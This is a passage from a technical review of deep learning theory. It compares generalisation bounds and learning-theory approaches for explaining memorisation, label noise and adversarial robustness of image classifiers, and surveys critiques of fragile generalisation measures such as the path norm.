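Sefidgaran and colleagues extend their compression argument to any learning algorithm that memorises. They require only that compressing the model changes the generalisation gap by a limited amount, which is a weaker condition than requiring the same accuracy. Their bound on the gap shrinks as 1/√n for convex problems with a generalised linear form, and as 1/n^(1/4) without convexity. For n = 50,000 training examples and constants of 1, the bounds are 0.4% and 6.7%.

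### The approaches against the findings

The table compares these approaches with the list of findings. "Smoothness bounds" includes the law of robustness and the lemma in *Does Order Matter*.

| Finding | Smoothness bounds | Rules and facts | Dense Hopfield network | Membership information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels generalise, random ones do not | No | Yes | In part | In part |
| The cost of fitting wrong labels varies | No | Yes | No | No |
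| Memorising rare examples helps | No | No | No | No |
| Label noise raises adversarial risk faster than test error | No | No | No | No |
| Networks with right labels are vulnerable | No | No | In part | No |
| Adversarial training overfits | In part | No | No | In part |
| Size helps robustness but is not enough | In part | No | By analogy | No |

Two rows contain only "No", even though more specialised theories cover them. Feldman's long-tail theory explains the value of rare examples, but it defines no distance between data points, so it can't describe an attacker making small changes to an example. Hao and Zhang's theorem covers the effect of label noise, but only for linear regression and very wide networks that behave like it. Joining the two theories would require a mathematical description of data with both rare kinds and realistic distances, and nobody has a good one for photographs.

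### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose a research programme called learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that study motion. The theory would start from the equations of training and predict measurable averages, such as test error, instead of proving worst-case guarantees. Their seven requirements include that the theory be predictive, that it cover training, internal representations and final weights together, and that it specify where it fails.

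Theory has had some early successes. Recent work cited by Simon and colleagues models the entire path of training in realistic networks, for several optimisers that use the whole training set at each step. The path follows smooth descent on the loss plus a penalty on the loss's curvature. Other work lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one.

Simon and colleagues regard the statistical and information-theoretic approaches as insightful but incomplete. The statistical approach attributes generalisation to a bias towards simple functions and the information-theoretic approach to compression of the data, but neither yet shows how the architecture and gradient descent produce that bias or compression. Sceptics point out that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers now have far more phenomena to study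 and can test ideas easily.

None of their ten open directions mentions memorisation or adversarial robustness. The closest are whether training implicitly minimises some measure of complexity, and what a theory of natural data would look like. If researchers knew which measure of complexity training minimises, they could begin to predict which of the four classifiers above would result from training.

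Robustness may still be a hard case for this programme. Adversarial risk is an average over inputs, but around each input it depends on the worst point. Random noise rarely lands on that point, so typical behaviour near an input is a poor guide to the worst case. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted settings, and most proofs about robustness apply to such settings.

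### Measures that move when predictions do not

Many quantities that once seemed to explain generalisation have turned out not to. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures computed from a trained network are fragile, meaning that small changes in training alter them drastically while test error barely changes.

One example is the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path through the network. They trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with different numbers of examples and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate:

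| Training method | Path norm with few examples | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, rate 0.01 | About 100,000 | Falls steadily |
| Adam (another optimiser), rate 0.01 | About 0.1 | Changes direction |
| Adam, rate 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | Falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

The test error was similar in all three cases. In another experiment, changing Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten reversed how the path norm responded to label noise.

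They also prove that this kind of change can happen without affecting the network's predictions. In networks whose output doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, a suitable schedule of rising learning rates makes the weights grow enormously while the network computes the same function at every step. Any measure based on the size of the weights then grows too.

A widely used PAC-Bayes measure, which compares the trained weights with a reference distribution, was less sensitive to the optimiser. But it failed to reflect the difficulty of the data, giving nearly identical values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder. A bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set did track both the difficulty of the data and the amount of label noise. Zhang and Louis don't reject measures based on the weights, but they ask anyone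 who proposes a measure to test it for fragility, and they recommend designs that ignore changes in the scale of the weights. They also call for ways to compute measures of the learned function for modern networks, which they describe as a major open challenge.

They acknowledge the objection that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which function a network learns. They answer that a measure should change when the predictions change, and only then. By that standard, the bound based on random weights is also incomplete, because it relies on an infinite-width approximation that leaves out the optimiser and can't reflect features learned in training.

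Like the path norm, the Lipschitz constant L depends on the scale of the scores. This is a weakness because ordinary training tends to keep increasing that scale after the network has fitted its data, so L can rise while adversarial risk stays the same. Dividing the score by L, as von Berg and colleagues do, removes this problem, but a steep spike that no input can reach can still inflate L.

### Training, functions or data

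The other sceptical argument is that worst-case theorems leave out what training does. Bubeck and Sellke's law requires label noise, and they think a law for clean labels would have to consider the dynamics of learning. Farné et al. and Simon et al. also give priority to training, though Simon et al. want a theory of data alongside it. Zhang and Louis see promise in measures of functions, because their bound tracks test error on simple datasets without any information about the optimiser.

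The evidence favours including the training method in a theory of adversarial risk. A measure that depends only on the architecture and the original training set has the same value for ordinary and adversarial training, so it cannot explain why ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers can lose all their accuracy under a small attack while adversarially trained ones keep much of theirs. Counting the perturbed training images as data would not remove the need for a theory of training, because those images depend on the network's current weights.
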